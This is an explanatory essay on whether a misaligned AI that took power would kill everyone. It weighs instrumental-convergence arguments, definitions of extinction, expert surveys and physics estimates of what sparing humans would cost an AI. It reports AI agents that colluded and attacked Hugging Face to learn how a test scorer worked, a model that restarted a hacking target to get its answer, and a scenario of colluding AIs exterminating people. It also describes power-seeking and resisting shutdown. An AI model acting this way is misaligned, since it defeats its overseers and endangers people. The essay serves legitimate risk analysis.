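# Would an AI that seized power kill everyone? The step from AI takeover to extinction

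## Background: from machine revolt to human extinction

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world without human consent. An AI is misaligned if its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. A takeover by definition causes disempowerment, meaning that people lose control of their collective future, whether or not they survive. Human extinction is a narrower outcome, in which no living human remains. People who warn of a takeover very often make the further claim that it would kill everyone, and some also claim that it would end all life on Earth.

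Whether an AI would revolt and whether it could win are disputed questions with a large literature. Extinction is a further question, about what would happen to eight billion people if an AI did revolt and win.

### Two stories of machine revolt

The worry is older than the electronic computer. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot" along with a robot revolt that wipes out humanity. A factory makes the robots from artificial flesh as cheap labour, and by the time they rebel they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They rebel out of hatred, mixed with ambition. A factory engineer has secretly made a few hundred of them more irritable and human, and their leader, Radius, announces that he wants to be "master over people". The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman, save the factories, railways,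 mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

The killing turns out to be a mistake by the robots' own standards. They cannot reproduce, and the only written instructions for making them burned on the day of the revolt. They also killed the engineer who might have worked out the method again after years of experiments. Eight million robots die within a year, and the rest have about two decades left. They offer Alquist the whole earth in exchange for the secret, but he does not know it and tells them to find other people. Their expeditions find none. Čapek's humanity was already dying out before the massacre, because births had stopped after robots left people with nothing to do. Other life survives the revolt, and in the epilogue a robot comes across two dogs and their puppies in an overgrown garden.

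Fred Saberhagen (1963), in *Without a Thought*, the first of his many Berserker stories, imagined something more thorough, a machine whose builders had set it "to destroy anything that lived". A berserker is a spacefaring fortress, left over from a forgotten war, that can pound the surface of an inhabited planet into dust and steam in two days. It can talk, and it offers to play a game with a human pilot, but only to find out whether its weapon has disabled his mind. In the later stories, its builders turn out to be among its victims. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* entry describes the machines as "life-hating", but in the first story the war against life is "unconscious" and the machine simply carries out a command. Saberhagen, in *The Berserker Story*, recalled that he made the machine up on the spot, because he had plotted the destruction of a deadly menace before deciding what the menace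 was.

Čapek gave his robots hatred and Saberhagen gave his machines an order, and either is enough to explain the extinction in the story. The modern argument about AI can't rely on either, so it needs another explanation for why an AI would kill everyone.

### From hatred to indifference

Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) retells an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An AI's only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. More computing equipment raises the chance of a proof, so the AI turns the entire planet into computing equipment. It may correctly predict that people would object, but this doesn't change what it does, because its goal gives no weight to objections. Turner stresses that the AI has no "ill will". Minsky's machine is an indifferent AI, meaning one that gives no weight to whether people live.

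Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the first widely read argument for expecting real systems to behave like that in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His opening example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More hardware would make it better at chess, so it has a reason to acquire hardware. If someone rewrites its goal, it will stop trying to win at chess, so it has a reason to guard the goal. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself or acquire things. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers deliberately counteract them.

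The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two theses in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence here means an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. Most people want money for instrumental reasons. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual list of these aims: self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving cognitive abilities, and keeping one's goals unchanged.

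Bostrom's other thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It is meant to counter the hope that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to be kind. Turner's practical version of the point is that an AI may well know what people wanted it to do and still not do it. Bostrom's thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones the training of actual AI systems is likely to produce.

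Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to treat AI as a threat to human survival, summed up the danger in 2008 by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." This is probably the best-known line in the field, but taken literally it is a weak argument, because an AI would gain very little material from human bodies. Eight billion people at fifty kilograms each have a total mass of about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> kilograms, which is less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms.

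The line works better as shorthand for a wider claim, which Bostrom spelled out in 2014. People consist of usable matter, but they also depend on many local resources to stay alive, and an AI that sought resources without limit could take those. People could then starve or die of heat even if their bodies were not worth dismantling. Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky's, therefore bases his argument on energy.

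### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the case for extinction runs as follows.

1. The AI is misaligned.
2. It seeks power over people, because power serves its goals.
3. It wins, and the result is a takeover.
4. It then has a use for what people need to live, or a reason to remove them.
5. Nothing outweighs that use or that reason.

Conclusion: everyone dies.

Much writing on the subject argues at length for the first three premises and then states the conclusion, which does not follow from them. An AI's goals can conflict with its developers' intentions, and it can take power, without everyone dying. Suppose developers train an AI on human approval, and it ends up with the goal of having as many people as possible press a button marked "satisfied". It takes over the world to secure the supply of button-pressers. This AI is misaligned, has sought power and has won, so premises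 1 to 3 are all true of it. But it needs living people, possibly more than there are now, though their lives might be wretched. An indifferent AI could also meet the three premises and kill nobody, provided it worked far from anything people need.

The gap is easy to miss because the best-known formal argument never had to cross it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six premises about power-seeking AI, which David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates:

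- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
- The problem will grow until humanity as a whole is disempowered.
- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

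An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction is one way to suffer such a loss, but a species that lives on for a million years under machine rule, with no say in its future, may have suffered it too. Carlsmith's conclusion can therefore be true in a world where nobody has died. Yet Swoboda and colleagues summarise his report as concerned with disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction. They also propose to use "existential risk" primarily for the risk of extinction, on the grounds that the present debate is mostly about that. Their own reconstruction of the case for a rogue AI has five steps:

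- People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
- The AI adopts instrumental goals such as survival and resources.
- It improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- It resists when people try to shut it down or correct it.
- Its superiority makes it virtually impossible for them to regain control.

And there the reconstruction stops, at lost control. The authors mention a clash with people's survival at the outset, but no step derives it.

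Turner makes the same jump within a few pages. He opens with two scenarios, one in which thousands of narrow commercial systems compete for human attention and money, and one in which trained agents collude and take resources from people. Both end with humanity having effectively lost control of the future. He then puts the probability that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. He says he will not lay out the full case for that number and refers readers to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Still, a reader could accept both scenarios, which are about losing control, without accepting that humanity would go extinct. Surveys and public statements about AI risk also obscure the difference between losing control and extinction, though in other ways.

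Critics have mostly challenged an earlier part of the argument. Thorstad disputes premise 2, the claim that the AI seeks power. He grants that power would help an agent reach many different goals, but argues that it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals at once and do not sacrifice all the others to one. Money is useful to him, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument also needs the agent to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and in his view that follows even less.

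Thorstad applies the same scepticism to a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which provides the mathematical support for instrumental convergence. The theorem concerns simplified decision problems in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Being switched off leads to no other state, while staying on leads to many. For most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, the agent does best by staying on. Thorstad replies that this result describes a collection of hypothetical agents. He argues that training does not assign goals by rearranging rewards, and that the number of bad goals an agent might have had is weak evidence about the goal it has.

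That objection to the theorem seems right as far as it goes, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer (Russell's example of a badly specified goal), and it declined on moral grounds. The answer is good evidence that the model understands the instruction better than a naive optimiser would. It is weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do because, as Turner points out, knowing what people want is different from doing it. In any case, someone who grants the takeover for the sake of argument has already granted premise 2. Thorstad's distinction still applies after the takeover, since an AI that could use the land people live on would not necessarily take it if doing so would kill them.

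The extinction claim therefore depends mainly on premises 4 and 5. Premise 4, that the AI has a use for what people need or a reason to remove them, covers two different motives. The first is usually described as industrial expansion, in which AIs rapidly increase their machines, factories and power use after a takeover. This could take up farmland and sunlight or make the planet too hot to live on. The second motive is to stop people from fighting back or building a rival AI. It is strongest while the takeover could still fail, and may fade once people can no longer do any harm.

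Premise 5 is that nothing outweighs these motives, but several things might. The AI might depend on people for labour or knowledge, as Čapek's robots found out too late. It might have slight concern for people, meaning a very small preference that existing people survive. A seriously misaligned AI could still have slight concern, and whether it would be enough to save people depends on how much the AI would have to give up to act on it. The AI might also satisfy this preference in an unwelcome way, by keeping each person only as an upload, a running computer copy of that person's mind. If extinction means that no living human remains, a world with only uploads counts as extinction. An author who counts uploads as survivors will report a lower risk than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

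The strangest reason an AI might spare people is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. An AI that has taken over Earth might let people live because it expects powerful agents elsewhere to predict that choice and favour its goals in return. Premise 5 fails if even one of these reasons is strong enough to keep some people alive.

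## Naming the outcome: lost control, mass death or extinction

If "some people" survive an AI takeover, that could mean eight billion people living much as they do now, or a few hundred in an enclosure. Writers on AI risk often use one phrase for both outcomes, and sometimes for extinction too. Readers have to work out which outcome a claim covers before they can weigh the evidence for it.

### A scale of outcomes

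Most of the outcomes differ on two points: who holds power, and who is alive.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Who is alive |
|---|---|---|
| Disobedience | People | Everyone, or nearly everyone |
| Takeover | Misaligned AIs | Anything from the whole population to nobody |
| Disempowerment with survivors | Misaligned AIs | Most people, with no say in their collective future |
| Billions of deaths | AIs or people | Whoever escaped |
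| Survival only in captivity or as uploads | Misaligned AIs | A remnant that the AIs keep, or running copies of people's minds |
| Extinction | Misaligned AIs | Nobody |

A takeover is an event that might lead to the outcomes listed below it. These outcomes can overlap, since an AI might kill seven billion people and confine the rest. Mass death can also happen without a takeover. An AI could release a pandemic but fail to take control, leaving the survivors in charge. Survival isn't always the milder result, because an AI might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

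Authors define extinction differently, even though it looks like the clearest of these outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strict biological sense, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. By that definition, a catastrophe that leaves one person alive is not extinction, and neither is the massacre in Čapek's play, which spares one man, although humanity has no future after it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the loss of a population able to reproduce as a separate outcome, which leads to extinction only under further assumptions about biology and the remaining technology.

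Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans. If 99.9% of people died, about eight million would survive. That might well count as omnicide, but humanity would not be extinct.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover leaves everyone dead within 300 years. He counts people as alive if they agreed to become uploads, and as dead if an AI has rewired them without their consent to have wildly different preferences.

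*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a stranger case, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms all day and excitedly approve of everything. Soares would not call these creatures survivors, because in the comments under his post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) he does not count an AI as having spared us if it builds an improved imitation of humanity.

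A forecaster may give different dates for loss of control and extinction. Amadori and colleagues also quote the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but put human extinction at ten to twenty. Other forecasts have no date. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records an estimate of about 50% for human extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Irving gave no time horizon in the statement Klainerman cites, so nobody can compare his number with a forecast for the next decade or century.

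### Disobedience: the Hugging Face incident

Loss of control, the mildest outcome on the scale, now has a well-documented example. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their assigned tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

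The agents only wanted a passing mark. Many had tasks that an oversight in the test had made impossible, so they looked for another way to pass. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test, rather than by stealing the answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, and hundreds of them attacked a company to learn about that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

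A photo caption in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as having "escaped" OpenAI's control. That is accurate if it means that a developer lost control of some of its programs for a few days. People who warn that humanity will lose control of its future mean something much larger, and using the same word for both makes them seem more alike than they are.

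The incident is poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do after a takeover. The agents were trying to get a pass mark, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were seeking power over people. They never had to choose between passing and a human life, so their behaviour doesn't show how much weight they would give to one. They also badly misread their own situation, which a superintelligence presumably would not do.

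The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about revolt. The agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, and some risked their own pass mark by running experiments to gather information for the group. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That seems fair as a warning that AIs may band together and disobey.

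### What the best-known claims cover

Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI ends with the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which doesn't require any deaths. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) cite it in support of a broader outcome, an "AGI takeover catastrophe" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They define this as a takeover in which people lose control over their future, lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or go extinct. Their reasoning about power supports only the loss of control and doesn't show how often extinction would follow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more careful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they write that losing control "could endanger our very survival."

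The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, used the strongest word, "extinction", in a one-sentence statement in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no probability or mechanism, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1%, and expected it to come from terrorists with an AI-designed virus, could have signed in good faith.

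Amadori and colleagues nevertheless cite the statement as a reflection of the "extinction doctrine", their name for the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and suffer either extinction or permanent disempowerment. They concede that the doctrine includes outcomes in which people survive, either subjugated or after civilisation collapses. They keep the name because extinction is the doctrine's most common prediction and they consider the other outcomes similar in magnitude and just as irrevocable. That may be a reasonable view of how bad the outcomes are, but it doesn't show which of them would happen.

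The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, attributes to "some experts" a belief in outcomes "as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). A reader who cites this passage only as expert support for extinction leaves out marginalisation, which humanity would survive.

Probably the most quoted number in the debate comes from a survey question that combines extinction with disempowerment. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, describes the headlines that followed as all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could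 wipe out humanity.

The headlines went wrong because the question covers two outcomes that exclude each other. Write *E* for extinction and *D* for permanent disempowerment with survivors. The researchers estimated

P(*E* or *D*) = P(*E*) + P(*D*),

which is only an upper limit on P(*E*). Suppose one researcher thinks a takeover 20% likely and expects one takeover in four to kill everyone, with people living on powerless in the other three. She answers 20%, and her probability of extinction is 5%. A colleague thinks a takeover only 5% likely but certain to kill everyone. He answers 5%, and his probability of extinction is also 5%. The survey shows a fourfold disagreement between two people who agree on the risk of extinction. It also hides their real dispute, which is over how often a takeover would lead to extinction.

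Later surveys have reused the merged question. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, from people who had chosen to attend. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question. "Existential risk" is an accurate label for the result, because permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, but many readers will take it to mean extinction. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls of experts. If so, they share those polls' ambiguity.

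A different question in the 2023 survey used extinction only as an example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The same paper cites Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. The paper elsewhere sets out what "avoiding extinction" would require, but neither the survey answer nor Amodei's remark is an estimate of extinction.

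People discussing AI often leave their definitions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and classed 39.7% of the definitional premises as implicit. But optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly over forecasts and claims about cause and effect. Clearer definitions would probably not settle the argument, though they would let people see which forecast they were arguing about.

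*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, names the outcome in its title. "It" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and the book claims that such a system would be misaligned, take over and kill everyone. Greenblatt, who offered his notes for Redwood Research as relevant to the discussion of the book, rejects the step from takeover to extinction. He finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and his own guess for extinction is nearer one in four. Even so, he wrote the notes to explain why he thought extinction much more likely than someone else did, and their subtitle predicts that large fractions of people will die.

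Sienicki and Sienicki set out what anyone making a claim as strong as the book's title would have to prove. People live in scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt, so evidence that an AI could wreck the world's institutions is not evidence that it could kill everyone. They ask for a separate argument for each step from the initial failure to the final outcome, including an explanation of why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. They give no probability of their own.

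This is a sound rule of evidence, but being scattered protects people better against an undirected disaster than against a superintelligence that has already taken over. A pandemic may never reach a remote island, whereas an AI that wanted the islanders dead could search for them, and one that overheated the planet would kill them without having to find them. So after a takeover, the burden of proof shifts from whether the AI could kill everyone to whether it would.

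### Whether the difference matters

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Soares's 2023 post in its comments. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. Another commenter agreed with him and wrote that most people care far more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls the "cosmic endowment", meaning the resources of the reachable universe. Telling them that everyone would almost certainly die, without believing it, would be using "deceptive rhetoric" to frighten people who care less about distant galaxies. The commenter compared this to climate activism, where activists should not claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

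The charge applies only to someone who doesn't believe the claim, and Soares replied that he believed it. In every future he found plausible, humanity went through something he would squarely call death. He agreed that "humanity will die" would be the wrong words if humanity lived on within the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

He also conceded that he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo. He wrote that he had given such possibilities little thought because they matter little compared with the loss of everything else the universe could have held. He added that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they still warn their friends of lethal dangers without mentioning it. The commenter thanked him for the clarification and said the remaining objections were about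 the facts.

So the exchange gives no reason to think that Soares said something he didn't believe. It is less clear that his audience understood him. People who hear that everyone will die are unlikely to guess that the speaker thinks some humans might be kept alive in a zoo. One reader of the thread had assumed that literal extinction made up more than 90% of the outcomes, and was surprised that so many commenters disagreed. That reader no longer knew what "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, was supposed to measure.

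Greenblatt thinks few decisions should depend on whether someone expects a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, or puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%, because either way humanity loses power and probably most of the value of its future. Christiano similarly finds the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares whether humanity goes on to build a flourishing civilisation.

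How far they are right depends on what a person values. For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive and puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, the expected toll is 200 million if a takeover kills 25% of people on average, and 720 million if it kills 90%. The second figure is 3.6 times the first, but 200 million expected deaths would already justify very large efforts to prevent a takeover. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, the difference almost disappears, because the AI controls the galaxies in both cases and eight billion lives are few compared with the number that might have followed.

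People who count present lives and people who count the far future disagree when a choice involves a trade-off. Greenblatt mentions measures that would save lives during failed takeover attempts without stopping an eventual takeover. The first group would value these measures highly, while the second would see little value in them. The two groups also disagree about the timing of AI development. A woman who hopes that advanced AI will cure her father might accept a 10% risk of a takeover that most people survive, but refuse the same risk of one that kills her whole family.

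Even on the long-run view, extinction and disempowerment are about equally bad only if the disempowerment is permanent. If survivors had even a small chance of regaining influence over the centuries, extinction would be worse for the long-run future too, because it would remove that chance. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanence needs separate evidence, since not recovering by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

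Soares doubts that many people really care only about present lives. He says many profess to care mainly about themselves and their loved ones, but he guesses that on reflection they would see they were mistaken. He offers no evidence for this, and a public warning has to inform people who haven't changed their minds. A parent who mainly wants to know whether her children will live needs to know both the chance of a takeover and the chance that people survive one.

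## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

Industrial expansion after a takeover could kill everyone without the AI setting out to do so. How likely this is depends partly on how much the AI would have to give up to avoid it. We can estimate some of that using basic physics.

### Taking the biosphere and the Sun

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people and other sentient life could burn living things as fuel. He estimates that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he is quoting this from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years. The extra energy would let the AI think, build and launch spacecraft a little sooner, so it could reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

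The usual reply is that an AI wouldn't need the biosphere because there is far more energy elsewhere. Soares answers that much of that energy is in the Sun, and that taking it would kill people too. The AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output, and he expects Earth to freeze behind it. Freezing is less certain than he suggests, because collectors between Earth and the Sun would have to radiate the energy they used back out as infrared heat, and some of that heat would reach the planet. But crops can't grow on infrared, so outdoor farming would end either way.

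Soares's argument depends mainly on his next point, that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. An AI indifferent to life would gain from burning the biosphere whenever that yielded more energy than the AI used to collect it. The gain would be very small. If Soares's figure holds for the whole planet, the biosphere contains as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth in ten days, and the Sun gives off that much, in all directions, in about 0.4 milliseconds.

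All this assumes an AI that always wants more energy, but it might instead use a few gigawatts and stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses that possibility in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training a system to solve hard problems makes it persistent. For example, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 was attempting a hacking exercise when the target computer failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a way to start a fresh copy of the target, and had the copy print the answer. Finally, he suggests that if training leaves an AI with a hundred goals, more energy will probably always serve at least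 one of them a little better.

The o1 episode is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since the model's task ended once it had the answer. The argument from many goals is better, because an AI needs only one open-ended goal to want the whole Sun. Ryan Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that if several AIs share power, a few that want rapid growth are enough unless the others restrain them. But an AI with many goals is also more likely to have one that concerns people.

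### The ending of *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a story about industrial expansion. The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, secretly agree on a joint successor called Consensus-1. The American AI cares about people's preferences about as much as most people care about insects' preferences, and Consensus-1 inherits its values. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the special economic zones that governments set aside for them, as well as large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 then gets permission to build in areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

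The expansion then leads to extinction because Consensus-1 deliberately kills people to clear the land, not because they starve in the dark or die of heat. It finds people "too much of an impediment", silently infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, and triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

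*AI 2027* has robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival", and says in a footnote that arguably only a few people actually died. This is still extinction under the strict biological definition. The summary of *AI 2027* doesn't mention humans being an impediment. In it, the AI releases the weapon once it has enough robots, then carries on industrialising.

The scenario doesn't specify how much Consensus-1 would have lost by sparing people. According to another footnote, the AI could preserve Earth if Earth were special to it, and harvest Mercury and the asteroids instead. Consensus-1 has no rival by then, and it has already waited "unusually long (by human standards)" before turning on people, to be sure of winning. It could probably have waited a little longer without losing much. The story therefore requires only an AI that sees no reason to give anything up to keep people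 alive, even if it would lose little by doing so.

### The price of sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, about 1.496 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*, about 6.37 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres. The planet's share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

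π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives rounded figures of 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts for the sunlight that Earth intercepts and 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts for the Sun, which come to five parts in ten billion.

An AI with a Dyson sphere could therefore leave a gap for Earth and lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. An AI whose economy was still doubling every year would make up the loss with about a fiftieth of a second of growth.

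Keeping people alive could take even less light than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to MIRI's article, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. People get this energy from food, which takes far more energy to grow than it contains. But even if it took a thousand times as much, the total would be two parts in a trillion.

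### The price of delay

Paul Christiano, a critic of Soares, thinks an AI that spared people would lose more from the delay than from the resources it gave up. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that developing as fast as possible will wreck the human habitat, so an AI that keeps Earth livable will have to go somewhat slower. He guesses that the delay would be nearer a month than a year, and he thinks it would be hours or days in the very fast takeoffs that MIRI's researchers tend to expect. He puts the resources an AI could gain by killing everyone at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

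Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research is similar. Keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. The survivors might live in a shelter on a ruined planet. Preserving Earth itself would take more, though he thinks still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

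The lengths of these delays are guesses, but anyone can check the conversion from delay to resources. Space is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating, so a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Ord puts the radius of the region that anything leaving Earth now could affect at 16.5 billion light years, and this radius shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the region loses three times that proportion of its volume:

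3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> a year,

which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. In absolute terms, about three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach slip away each year.

At that rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt's "well less than one billionth" is therefore correct for a delay of a month or a year. Christiano's range of one part in a trillion to one part in a billion corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. The proportions are much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. Ord cautions that they may not hold if the standard model is wrong.

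Waiting also loses resources because stars burn fuel in the meantime. The Sun will last about ten billion years in its present phase, so each year it burns roughly one ten-billionth of the fuel for that phase. This loss is smaller than the loss from expansion and doesn't change the result much.

### The price of keeping Earth cool

Christiano thinks a climate ruined by rapid industrialisation is a more important and more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Industry could overheat the planet even without burning coal, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), so extra heat warms the planet until it loses heat as fast as it gains it.

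Earth absorbs about 1.22 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, some 70% of what arrives, and its surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Suppose that the greenhouse effect stays fixed, so that the surface temperature keeps the same ratio to the temperature at which the planet radiates. If industry adds *P* watts of heat and the surface warms to *T*, then

(*T* / 288)<sup>4</sup> = 1 + *P* / (1.22 × 10<sup>17</sup>).

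For a rise of 10°C, the left side is (298 / 288)<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.146. So *P* is 14.6% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. That is about 900 times the 20 terawatts (2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts) that humanity uses now. Ten doublings would slightly exceed that increase, since they multiply a quantity by 1,024.

| Rise in surface temperature | Added heat (watts) | Multiple of today's power | Doublings from today |
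|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 85 | 6.4 |
| 10°C | 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 900 | 9.8 |
| 30°C | 5.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3,000 | 11.5 |
| 85°C (boiling point) | 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 11,000 | 13.4 |

A rise of 10°C would wreck much of the world's farming and make large parts of the tropics deadly, but it probably wouldn't kill people in the coldest regions or in cooled buildings. Less than four doublings later, water at the surface would boil. The warming would probably be faster than in the model, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If a third of the power were enough to cause the same warming, each row of the table would come about a doubling and a half sooner.

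The physicist Tom Murphy has made a similar extrapolation. UC San Diego Today reports his finding that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that such growth can't continue, and he says it is not a prediction. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam modelled planets with exponentially growing energy use and found that they eventually lose their liquid water. ScienceAlert quotes an estimate from their work that a century of such growth could add about 1°C.

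An AI could get there much sooner than Murphy's 400 years, which assume about thirty years for each doubling. *AI 2027* suggests that a robot economy might at first double in about a year, because a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. With yearly doublings, the first degree takes six or seven years, and ten degrees takes about ten. *AI 2027* also considers much faster growth, since plants and insects can double in weeks, and describes hypothetical artificial algae that double twice a day.

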